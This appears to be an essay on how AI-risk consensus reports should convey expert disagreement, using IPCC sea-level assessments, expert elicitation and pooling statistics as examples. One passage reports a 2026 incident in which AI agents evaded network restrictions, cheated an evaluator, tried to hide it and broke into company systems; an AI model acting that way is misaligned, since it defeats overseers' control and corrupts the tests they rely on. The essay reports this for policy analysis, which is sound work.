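# How consensus reports on AI risk should represent expert disagreement

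## What consensus reports on AI risk are and how experts can differ

A consensus report is a document in which many experts jointly state what they know about a question, usually for policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has written such reports on climate since 1990, and since 2023 governments have asked for similar ones on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). AI experts disagree on several of the questions governments most want answered, including how likely people are to lose control of AI systems and how many jobs automation will destroy. Those who write a report together still have to produce one text, and how they treat their disagreements in it determines whether policymakers learn what the experts disagree about.

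### Who writes the reports, and for whom

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest series on AI. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 and drew on 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. A team of just over 30 people writes the text. Government nominees, senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion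 over the content. They write for policymakers but make no specific policy recommendations.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own body to review existing AI research for governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The Panel wrote the report for the UN's member states, in time for a meeting on AI governance in Geneva that month, and its next annual report is due for a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Besides Bengio, the two efforts share people such as Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who advised on the 2026 edition of his series and sit on the UN Panel. Readers should therefore not count agreement between the two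 bodies as two independent findings.

An alignment agenda is a paper, often with dozens of authors, that sets out which problems researchers should work on so that AI systems behave as intended. Researchers usually write these papers on their own initiative, for other researchers and for funders. An author who thinks one of the listed research directions is hopeless is in much the same position as a panel member who thinks the panel's report overstates a risk, because both put their names to a text that contains something they do not believe.

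### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Suppose ten experts each estimate the chance of some catastrophe by 2050. All ten might answer 10%, or seven might answer 1% and three 31%. The average is 10% in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would read the same.

When all ten answer 10%, they have a shared uncertainty, because they agree on roughly how open the evidence leaves the question. None of them has an argument that the others reject, and only new evidence will change their estimate much. The members of the split panel disagree. Three of them think the catastrophe is 31 times as likely as the other seven do, and no member believes the panel's average. Somebody on that panel has weighed the evidence badly or knows something that the rest do not, so it is worth asking the members for their reasons before anyone collects more data.

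Consensus reports contain both shared uncertainty and disagreement among experts. On biological weapons, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, remain poorly understood. The Panel presents this uncertainty as a gap in everyone's knowledge. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others find them implausible, and they conclude that the risk is of "uncertain likelihood". But the sceptics they describe take a definite position, arguing that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. "Uncertain" is therefore a poor description of the experts' positions, though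 it fairly describes that of a minister who cannot tell which experts to believe.

A single question can also involve both. The UN Panel cannot say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. Forecasters still publish figures, which differ widely because they rest on different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work it will create.

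### Evidence, forecasts, definitions and values

Experts can look at much the same studies and differ over what has already happened, for example to employment. Bengio and colleagues cite research from Denmark and the United States that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. They also cite studies in which employment in the most exposed occupations fell for people early in their careers but held steady or rose for older workers, which suggests that the effect depends on age. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead emphasises differences between countries. It compares a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among exposed US workers aged 22 to 25 with effects close to zero in Danish data, and concludes that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Both accounts could be partly right, but they lead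 to different expectations for a young Danish translator. This disagreement is about evidence, and employment figures broken down by age and country would do much to settle it.

Two economists could accept every employment figure to date and still disagree about 2040. Some expect AI to have modest effects on overall employment. Others argue that wages and employment will fall a long way if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. Existing data can't settle a disagreement about forecasts. Later events may settle it, but they can fail to when the outcome depends on how people respond to the forecast. In the interim edition, Bengio and colleagues observed that experts often view the large risks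 differently because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit them. If governments take precautions and the harm never occurs, experts could still disagree about whether the precautions prevented it.

Disagreements about definitions are easier to resolve but also easier to miss. For Bengio and colleagues, loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a wider definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition does not consider whether people can regain control.

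The difference matters for the incident that prompted the Panel to write. Between May and July 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People then stopped them, which suggests that the incident doesn't meet the narrower definition. It arguably meets the wider one, although the Panel treats it as a warning of one possible route and considers "severe loss of control" separately. Two experts who agree on every fact about the incident could therefore give very different probabilities of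 loss of control by 2030. Bengio chairs or co-chairs both bodies, so the two definitions need not come from people with different beliefs.

Experts who accept the same facts, forecasts and definitions can still disagree about values. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a trade-off with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A country that runs such a model can keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to its own languages, and the producer cannot cut off its access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the producer can neither see misuse nor intervene. One expert may accept all of this and favour release because they consider dependence on a few foreign companies the greater wrong. Another may accept it and oppose release because the people harmed by misuse never agreed to the risk. Further research can change the estimated risk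 on each side, but it cannot determine how much safety is worth giving up for independence.

Most real disputes fall under more than one of these headings. An expert who calls loss of control unlikely may doubt the laboratory evidence, expect slower progress, or mean only irreversible loss of control. If a report includes only the word "unlikely", readers cannot tell which explanation applies.

### What a writing team can do when its members differ

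The split panel from the earlier example, with seven members at 1% and three at 31%, has six options if the catastrophe is loss of control.

| Choice | What the ten members could publish | What a reader still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the question out | Nothing on likelihood | That the members hold any views on it |
| Find vague wording that all can sign | "Loss of control is a possibility that deserves attention." | Whether the members mean 1% or 31% |
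| Give a range | "Estimates run from 1% to 31%." | Where most members stand |
| Describe the camps | "Some members expect monitoring to catch dangerous systems; others expect such systems to evade it." | How many members are in each camp |
| Count or name the holders of each view | "Seven members put the chance at 1% and three at 31%." | The reasons, unless the writers add them |
| Publish a dissent statement | A main text that gives 1%, with a signed objection from the other three | Nothing essential, if the reader gets as far as the objection |

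Leaving the question out and finding vague wording both hide a disagreement, while the other four choices document it. Vague wording usually relies on hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may", "plausible" or "some experts think". A dissent statement is an objection that the publisher prints with the report and attributes to whoever holds it. Teams can combine the choices, for example by giving a count and then each camp's reasons.

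Writers paper over disagreement when they avoid a question within their report's scope because they cannot agree on it. Some omissions instead reflect a decision about scope. The UN Panel leaves out military uses of AI because the General Assembly limited its work to the non-military domain. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Readers cannot infer from either decision whether the members agree on those subjects.

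Documenting disagreement can also mislead readers. A range looks the same whether every expert is unsure across all of it or the experts sit at opposite ends, so disagreement can look like shared uncertainty unless the writers label it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress until 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A reader cannot tell from this whether most experts consider all three possible or separate groups each favour one. Bengio and colleagues were clearer on a similar point in the interim edition, where they reported that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. But if a report describes camps without giving their sizes, readers can mistake three experts in a hundred for half the field.

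### Why writers paper over disagreement, and what it costs

There are reasonable arguments for experts to present a single shared view. Governments already hear conflicting advice about AI from companies, campaigners and their own officials, and a text signed by experts from dozens of countries gives them a common starting point. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), a United Nations University policy brief, describes expert consensus as a critical component of international cooperation on new technologies. A joint report also helps people who want governments to act. When the UN Panel published its findings, Secretary-General António Guterres declared that "the science is here" and told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That appeal would have been harder to make if the findings had come with a list of objections.

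Presenting a single view also protects against manufactured doubt. Tobacco companies, and later oil companies, worked for years to persuade the public that scientists disagreed about findings that few scientists disputed. A company that opposes new rules on AI could quote a genuine dissent statement for the same purpose, and few readers would check how many experts supported it.

The drawback is that readers may see more agreement than there is. The UN Panel's members state in a disclaimer that their report represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the earlier UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, contains almost the same sentence. Readers can learn from such a disclaimer that members may disagree, but not on which points. A panel could sign it if forty members each had one trivial reservation,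 or if a dozen rejected a central finding. Well-informed readers can still focus on the agreement. A commentary from Fudan University in China, for example, acknowledges that the Panel's job is to record divergences as well as agreement, and finds the report's true value in "a high degree of scientific consensus on a number of core issues".

A report that hides disagreement can conceal reassuring views as easily as alarming ones. If the ten imaginary experts write only that loss of control "deserves attention", an official cannot tell that seven of them put it at 1% and might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. But hiding disagreement matters most when a minority fears something severe and irreversible. The three experts who put the risk at 31% account for 93% of the panel's average estimate, so a report that gives only the majority view leaves out nearly all of the risk the panel estimated.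 The three may well be wrong, but an official deciding how much to spend on precautions still needs to know that they hold this view and why.

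## Deciding which questions get one joint answer

A writing team has to decide which questions to answer jointly before it drafts the answers. This was unusually hard for the team behind the IPCC's 2007 report. They agreed on most of what would make the sea rise this century, but not on how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into it. The report gave a numerical range for the part they could calculate and described the rest in words. Climate scientists have argued about that choice ever since.

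### Sea level in the 2007 report

The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099, depending on emissions. Most of the projected rise came from sea water expanding as it warms. The projection also included meltwater from glaciers and the balance between snowfall and melting on the surfaces of the two ice sheets.

Ice sheets also lose ice when glaciers carry it to the coast. Floating ice shelves hold many of these glaciers back, and when a large part of Antarctica's Larsen B shelf broke up in early 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up. Meltwater can also trickle through cracks and lubricate the base of the ice. No model could reproduce these processes properly in 2007, so for the published range the authors assumed that the extra flow measured between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, which added about 3.5 centimetres.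 They also calculated that the sea would rise 2 centimetres less if the speed-up faded, and that the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 centimetres if the speed-up grew in step with global temperature. They wrote that they could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was, and they gave no best estimate.

The summary for policymakers included these warnings. The heading above the figures was "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text below said "Larger values cannot be excluded". Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation at the meeting that approved the summary, still found the presentation muddled. He wrote on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) that the Germans had proposed taking ice flow out of the range, so that readers could see what the figures covered. They found no support, partly because the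 numbers could not be recalculated quickly. The Germans also failed to get a second warning into the summary, that the sea had risen by 1.8 millimetres a year between 1961 and 2003 while the models gave an average of 1.2.

Many journalists took the range as good news. The top figure in the IPCC's previous report, from 2001, had been 88 centimetres, and some articles announced that the IPCC had cut it to 59. Rahmstorf explained that the two figures were not comparable, because the older one included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, ran to a slightly later date and covered a wider share of the model results. Adjusted for all three, it comes to about 62 centimetres. Scientists' central expectations had hardly changed and their uncertainty about the ice had grown, yet the published range had narrowed.

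Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University, a lead author of several IPCC reports, told *IEEE Spectrum* (Peck, 2007) that reporters and officials took the range "as the full story". His example was Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who was citing it in the United States as proof that sea-level rise was no big deal. This evidence is anecdotal, and even 15 years later, according to *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), research on how well such presentations work was "limited and not systematic". Some readers with a lot at stake did look further. RealClimate (2010) reported that several groups had concluded that the rise by 2100 could exceed one metre, including the Delta Commission, which advised the government of the Netherlands, a country that depends on dikes.

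### The charge against consensus and the authors' reply

The best-known criticism appeared in *Science* that September. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes. Authors who must agree can agree most easily on a central projection, so they express that in numbers. Policymakers' thinking then stays close to those numbers because they saw them first. The outcomes that divide the authors, often the most extreme, get a sentence or nothing. The physical-science summary did not name the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

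The critics thought this had happened before, with the ozone layer. In passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they recalled that from 1974 scientists projected damage to the layer with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another group of reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the large seasonal ozone hole that scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. Some scientists had worried about the reactions beforehand, but assessors had generally played the worry down.

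In January 2008, five of the 2007 report's authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They called several of the criticisms misleading and quoted the summary's caveats. They noted that the summary also said the sea had probably stood 4 to 6 metres higher about 125,000 years ago, mainly because polar ice had retreated. It covered Antarctica as a whole, they explained, because policymakers need the total, and the east of the continent might be gaining ice while the west lost it. Most importantly, they said, nobody could yet use models to project changes in ice flow quantitatively. The critics answered that readers notice numbers and ignore qualifications, and that the IPCC could have used evidence from past climates or asked experts individually for their judgments.

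Solomon and colleagues were right about the text. Oppenheimer went too far in telling Peck that the IPCC "doesn't say the two things at once", because the exclusion was in the table's heading. But the heading also supports the critics' case, because journalists still reported that the danger had shrunk even though the caveat was directly above the figures.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to explain why the 2007 report gave no figure for West Antarctica. The 2001 authors had expected the ice sheet to stay stable this century and had estimated how fast it could disintegrate in the long run. New observations undermined that view while the 2007 authors were writing, and changes in the writing teams and chapters made it harder to agree on a replacement. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a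 consensus.

That finding weakens the charge less than it might seem to, because a team that publishes a number only when its members agree on one will drop the number when they disagree, even if nobody applies pressure. Other IPCC teams in 2007 followed a different rule. The team assessing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed the full spread of plausible values with probabilities, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, Curry (2012), a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, found no misconduct in this history. She blamed overconfidence in 2001 and the failure in 2007 to explain why the authors had become less certain.

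### Ice sheets in the 2013 and 2021 reports

By 2013 models of ice flow had improved, and the IPCC included an estimate of ice flow in its range for sea-level rise. For the highest emissions, it projected a rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 and called this range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. It said that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on ground below sea level could push the rise far above this range. It had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

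The IPCC gave two answers in 2021. Its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was 63 to 101 centimetres. It also said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but marked this statement as low confidence. The statement was based partly on a survey of individual experts' judgments, the method Oppenheimer had recommended in 2007. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues reviewed how regional planners had interpreted earlier IPCC ranges, and report in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023) that this work influenced the 2021 presentation.

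People still misread the IPCC's projections under the new format. In 2024 the UN secretariat, citing newer studies, warned in a brief that the sea could rise much further and sooner than the IPCC had assessed. Seventeen scientists objected in *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* (Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the brief's writers had misunderstood how the IPCC presented future sea-level rise and had given an unbalanced account of later research. The group included Oppenheimer, who had suggested in 2007 that governments might need full consensus assessments no more than once a decade. The seventeen defended the IPCC because it gives governments a common set of facts and keeps scientific disagreements from playing out in more political settings.

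The 2-metre figure could also turn out to be too high. *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (SciTechDaily, 2024) reports that researchers tested a severe IPCC scenario with high-resolution models and found that a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century was highly unlikely. The 2021 report kept the extreme case separate from its main range, so the main range can stand even if scientists come to reject the extreme case.

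### Why assessors may understate dangers

The climate scientist James Hansen suspected that career concerns contributed to scientists' caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen (2007) recalled that some scientists called Mercer alarmist and that their colleagues considered them more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. Hansen also believed that researchers who played down the dangers got funding more easily.

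Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared scientists' projections with what later happened. They found that scientists had underestimated key features of climate change more often than they had overestimated them, and called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientific norms, including restraint, dispassion and moderation, might cause it. A scientist who predicts a catastrophe can seem to violate those norms even when the evidence is good. The norms would affect someone writing alone as well as a panel, so this explanation doesn't depend on consensus.

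Oppenheimer, Oreskes and Jamieson, in *Discerning Experts* (2019), put more of the blame on joint writing. They studied assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise. In an article for Common Dreams (2019), they reported that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how quickly they may develop, though they found no evidence of fraud or manipulation and no reason to doubt that assessments reflect the views of the experts in a field. One apparent cause of the underestimates was univocality, "the felt need to speak in a single voice". Many scientists worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it to justify doing nothing. Oreskes told the public radio station CAI (2019) that the idea that scientists should reach consensus gained force only after the Second World War, for much the same reason.

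None of this research can show that seeking consensus caused the understatement, because there is no version of the 2007 report that the same scientists wrote without trying to agree. A glaciologist working alone in 2006 would also have lacked a good model of ice flow and might have been just as cautious. Researchers could test the effect by giving two panels the same studies and requiring only one of them to agree. But the evidence so far comes from case studies, and some of the cases were already well known because events had surprised the experts. The studies also share authors. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 criticism, the interview study, the "least drama" paper and *Discerning Experts*, and Oreskes co-wrote the last three.

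Some evidence counts against the view that the IPCC is too cautious. Another volume of its 2007 assessment gave a poorly supported, alarming date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, and neither joint authorship nor review caught the error. In a 2015 survey of 138 climate researchers in a German consortium, 72% judged the tone of IPCC reports appropriate, 10% too alarmist and only 7% too conservative. These researchers may share the habits that Brysse and colleagues describe, however, and far more of them had read the 2013–14 report than the earliest ones.

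### What joint answers have achieved

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, concluded that the world was likely to warm faster over the following century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Oppenheimer and colleagues, despite their criticism, credit that conclusion with helping to bring about the climate convention that governments adopted in 1992. Hulme recounts in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that John Houghton, who led the physical-science group, wrote of a high degree of consensus but also acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate".

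Proving that consensus produced the convention is as hard as proving that it hid the risk from ice. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann compared climate policy with the protection of the ozone layer and concluded that governments can pursue ambitious goals before scientists agree. Still, a government that doubts a single research group may find it harder to dismiss hundreds of scientists from many countries. For this reason, the commentary *Clarity on uncertainty* sided with the IPCC in the 2007 dispute and called broad agreement "the linchpin of its credibility".

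In *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk in Athens in May 2025, IPCC chair Jim Skea defended the panel's practice of seeking consensus and described how its statements on human influence had changed (Skea 2025). In 1995 its authors wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By the sixth assessment they called it unequivocal that people had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The earlier restraint makes the later statement more persuasive. The talk's title accurately describes the IPCC's rules, under which participants must use their best endeavours to reach consensus, but authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with it. Skea also acknowledged drawbacks. Governments had failed at three sessions to agree on a schedule for the next assessment, and at the latest session they could not even agree on the previous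 session's report.

The German researchers agreed less about the policy of speaking with one voice than about the quality of the reports. Half supported the policy, 27% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Support was stronger among traditional climate scientists than among economists and social scientists. This may be because a single joint answer suits physical measurements better than questions about how societies will respond, but the survey did not test this.

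In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argues that Bengio's reports bring evidence together but that no institution exists to create agreement where there is none. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, try a standing working group, a track for papers that work towards consensus, and debates with surveys of the community's views. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions about which tests of AI models are valid and reliable, and which measures, such as the computing power used in training, should determine whether a law applies to a model.

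Bommasani accepts the 2007 criticism that focusing on consensus may exclude or play down extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The proposal handles this mainly by choosing other questions. It leaves out whether governments should regulate AI at all, and relies on the hope that people who disagree about the largest risks can still agree on how to measure things. This approach may well work for tests and thresholds, but a minister could not learn from it how likely loss of control is.

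### When agreement is evidence

People trust a consensus because it seems unlikely that so many experts would all be wrong, but how unlikely depends on how they came to agree. Suppose three methods each have a one-in-five chance of pointing to the same false conclusion. If their errors are independent, all three will point to it less than 1% of the time. If their errors all come from the same flaw in a shared dataset, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third methods add nothing. Oppenheimer raised this problem with Peck, describing some climate models as "cousins" that can share the same bias.

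The philosopher Boaz Miller, as summarised by Hulme, sets three conditions for treating experts' agreement as a sign of knowledge. The experts should share standards of evidence and concepts, since otherwise they may be agreeing only on words. Different lines of evidence should appear to converge. The experts should also come from diverse social backgrounds, which makes it less likely that a shared prejudice explains their agreement. Hulme thinks these conditions are hard for the IPCC to meet because its authors come from so many disciplines. Panels on AI have the same difficulty, since they bring together computer scientists, economists and lawyers.

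Agreement is also weaker evidence when people seek it for its own sake. A panel whose members are free to disagree might be unanimous 80% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Its unanimity would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by eight. A panel that cannot publish until everyone agrees might reach unanimity 95% of the time for true claims and 90% for false ones, so its unanimity would raise the odds by only about 6%. Both panels would publish the same sentence, so readers need to know how the members reached agreement.

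In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued that demanding unanimity damages scientists' discussions and makes them less transparent. They thought that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves that deliberation. They recommended "deliberative acceptance," in which all members accept a position as the group's own while the group reports accurately who still disagrees. Members who lost the argument can then confirm that they got a fair hearing.

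Oppenheimer expected opponents of climate policy to exploit any published disagreement, but thought the debate was mature enough to withstand this. Claiming unanimity is also risky. Hulme observes that many of the IPCC's critics share its defenders' belief that good science leads everyone to the same answer. For people who believe this, one credible dissenter is enough to discredit the whole finding. A panel that has already published how large its minority was and why it disagreed is less vulnerable to an unexpected objection.

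### Choosing the questions

A writing team can use these arguments to sort its questions before drafting. Members should write down their answers separately before discussing them. If the answers already match, a joint statement will report a real agreement. If they converge only during drafting, the writers should explain what changed people's minds. The team should also ask whether each answer would still hold if one model, dataset or research group turned out to be wrong.

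Next, the members should check what the joint answer would leave out. An engineer who designed a sea wall for 59 centimetres in 2007 would have relied on a figure that excluded the most dangerous process. If an omission could change what a reader builds, buys or bans, the writers should put it in the same table as the main figure, with a number or the range of members' estimates. When members cannot agree on a severe risk, they should publish the disagreement as a finding.

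Many questions also need to be split so that a joint answer covers only the part the experts agree on. The table applies these checks to five questions about AI.

| Question | One joint answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI agents get around network restrictions without a person directing each step? | Yes | The incidents of 2026 show that they can |
| Has AI reduced employment among young workers in exposed jobs? | One for each country | US and Danish data differ, and a single global answer would hide this |
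| Which tests of dangerous abilities are valid and reliable? | Worth attempting | Further experiments can settle many of the disputes |
| How likely is loss of control by 2030? | No; publish the estimates and the reasons for them | Experts use different definitions and forecasts, and the highest estimates matter most for precautions |
| Should developers release the weights of their strongest models? | Only on the facts | The choice depends on how much safety people would give up for independence |

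A team also has to decide how much dissent should prevent a joint answer. If one member's objection were enough, a stubborn person could block any finding. A reasonable guide is the IPCC's rule, quoted by Skea, that a view counts if it has significant scientific or technical support. So a team can give a joint answer over the objection of a member who offers no evidence, but it should not do so over the objections of three members who have a serious argument, even if the other thirty-seven disagree with them.

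## Collecting individual judgments and reporting their spread

A panel that decides against a joint answer still has to find out what its members think. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting individual experts' judgments, often as probabilities. Glaciologists used it to estimate the ice losses that the IPCC had described only in words in 2007, and researchers have since applied it to AI. But even a panel that follows such a procedure carefully will hide the disagreement it has measured if it publishes only an average.

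### Private answers first

Suppose a panel's best-known member opens a meeting by putting the chance of loss of control at 10%. A colleague who had 1% in mind may now say 5%, out of deference or because they used the first number as a reference point. The minutes will then show a narrower range than the members first had in mind, and nobody can recover the original answers. If members write down their answers before the meeting, the organisers have a record of how much they disagreed before the discussion.

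Members should still agree on what the question means before they answer, including which definition of loss of control applies, but they should keep their estimates private. Once everyone has answered, the organisers can show the group the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and let members revise their answers privately.

A member may revise a judgment after discussion because a colleague made a good argument or because being the outlier is uncomfortable. The numbers look the same either way, so organisers should publish the spread from before and after the discussion, with the reasons members gave for changing their judgments.

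### Ice sheets and Cooke's method

For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading ice-sheet experts in 2010 to estimate what the IPCC had left open. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. For each quantity, an expert gave a median, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lay below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lay above it. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints a question from a later round, on how many millimetres Greenland's run-off will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C, with three blanks for the answer.

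Bamber and Aspinall combined the answers using a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. The organisers mix in "seed" questions from the same field whose answers they already know or can soon find out. The experts give three numbers for each seed question, as they do for the real ones.

Each expert then gets a score for accuracy. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the low numbers, 45% between the low number and the median, 45% between the median and the high number, and 5% above. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from those shares by chance as this expert did. To calculate this probability for N seed questions, Cooke compares 2N × Σ s ln(s/p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of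 freedom, where s is the share of true values that fell in each interval and p is the share that should have.

On 16 seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss two of the true values scores about 0.99. With four misses the score is 0.40, and with eight it is 0.001. These scores assume that the misses fall equally above and below the expert's ranges, and that the other true values fall equally on either side of the expert's medians.

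An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and scale the weights to add up to one. Under these rules, experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating what they believe.

Bamber and Aspinall had only four seed questions and would have liked more. Their weighted panel expected the ice sheets to add 29 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. Adding glaciers and the expansion of sea water gave a total rise of 33 to 132 centimetres. The IPCC's 2007 range, which left out any growth in ice flow, had an upper limit of 59 centimetres.

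Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Each expert attended a two-day workshop in 2018, either in Washington or near London. They discussed what the questions meant, then spent six to eight hours answering them alone. The next day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. For a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, their weighted answers gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 51 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. When other sources of sea-level rise were added, the estimated chance of a total rise above 2 metres was more than 5%. The IPCC drew on this survey for its low-confidence figure in 2021.

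Elicitation thus produced numbers, including the high ones that sea wall planners need, where consensus drafting had produced none that the participants could endorse. But only eight of the 22 experts passed the accuracy cutoff of 0.01 used for weighting, and the cutoff that gave the best combined score would have left two. Weighting can also change the answer. In the earlier surveys, Bamber and Aspinall asked how likely it was that the recent ice loss reflected a long-term trend rather than natural variability. The group's average was about 60% in both years with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights.

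Cooke and his co-authors think the weights are worth this. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) cite other researchers' analysis of 62 elicitations, which set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights generally did better than equal weights. The commentary also warns against averaging experts' low, middle and high numbers separately. If one expert expects a rise of 0 to 10 centimetres and another expects 90 to 100, averaging gives 45 to 55, a range both consider impossible. Combinations made this way failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 professional panels.

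An AI panel could use seed questions about next quarter's test scores or sales of computer chips. No one knows whether people who answer those well also judge loss of control well, and no one can check until it is too late to matter. A panel that uses performance weights should therefore also publish the equally weighted result and state how many members received no weight. Bamber and colleagues also reported some plain head counts in 2019, which let readers see disagreement without needing statistics. Seven experts thought the recent ice loss in West Antarctica was mostly natural variability, seven put more weight on outside causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight.

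### Two panels with the same average

Suppose ten experts on panel A each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. On panel B, eight experts say 1% and two say 46%. Panel B's mean is (8 × 1% + 2 × 46%) ÷ 10 = 10%, the same as panel A's. Panel B's median, the middle value when the answers are ranked, is 1%.

Forecasters often prefer a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so 1% corresponds to odds of 1/99, or 0.0101, and 46% to odds of 46/54, or 0.852. To pool panel B's answers, multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root:

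0.0101^0.8 × 0.852^0.2 ≈ 0.0245

Turning these odds back into a probability gives 0.0245 ÷ 1.0245, or about 2.4%.

Suppose a government will pay for precautions if the risk is above 5%, because they cost a twentieth of the damage they would prevent.

| Summary | Panel A | Panel B | Decision on panel B's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% | Pay for precautions |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10% | 2.4% | Don't pay |
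| Median | 10% | 1% | Don't pay |

Panel A's advice is the same whichever summary its report uses, but whoever picks the summary for panel B also decides what that panel advises, perhaps without noticing.

There are reasonable arguments for each choice. An official who thinks any of the ten experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, while the odds implied by the mean rise by only about half. But one very confident member can greatly lower the pooled figure. If one of the eight sceptics on panel B changed their answer from 1% to 0.001%, the pooled figure would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, while the mean would barely move. The median ignores such extremes, so panel B's median would still be 1% even if its two worried members said 99%.

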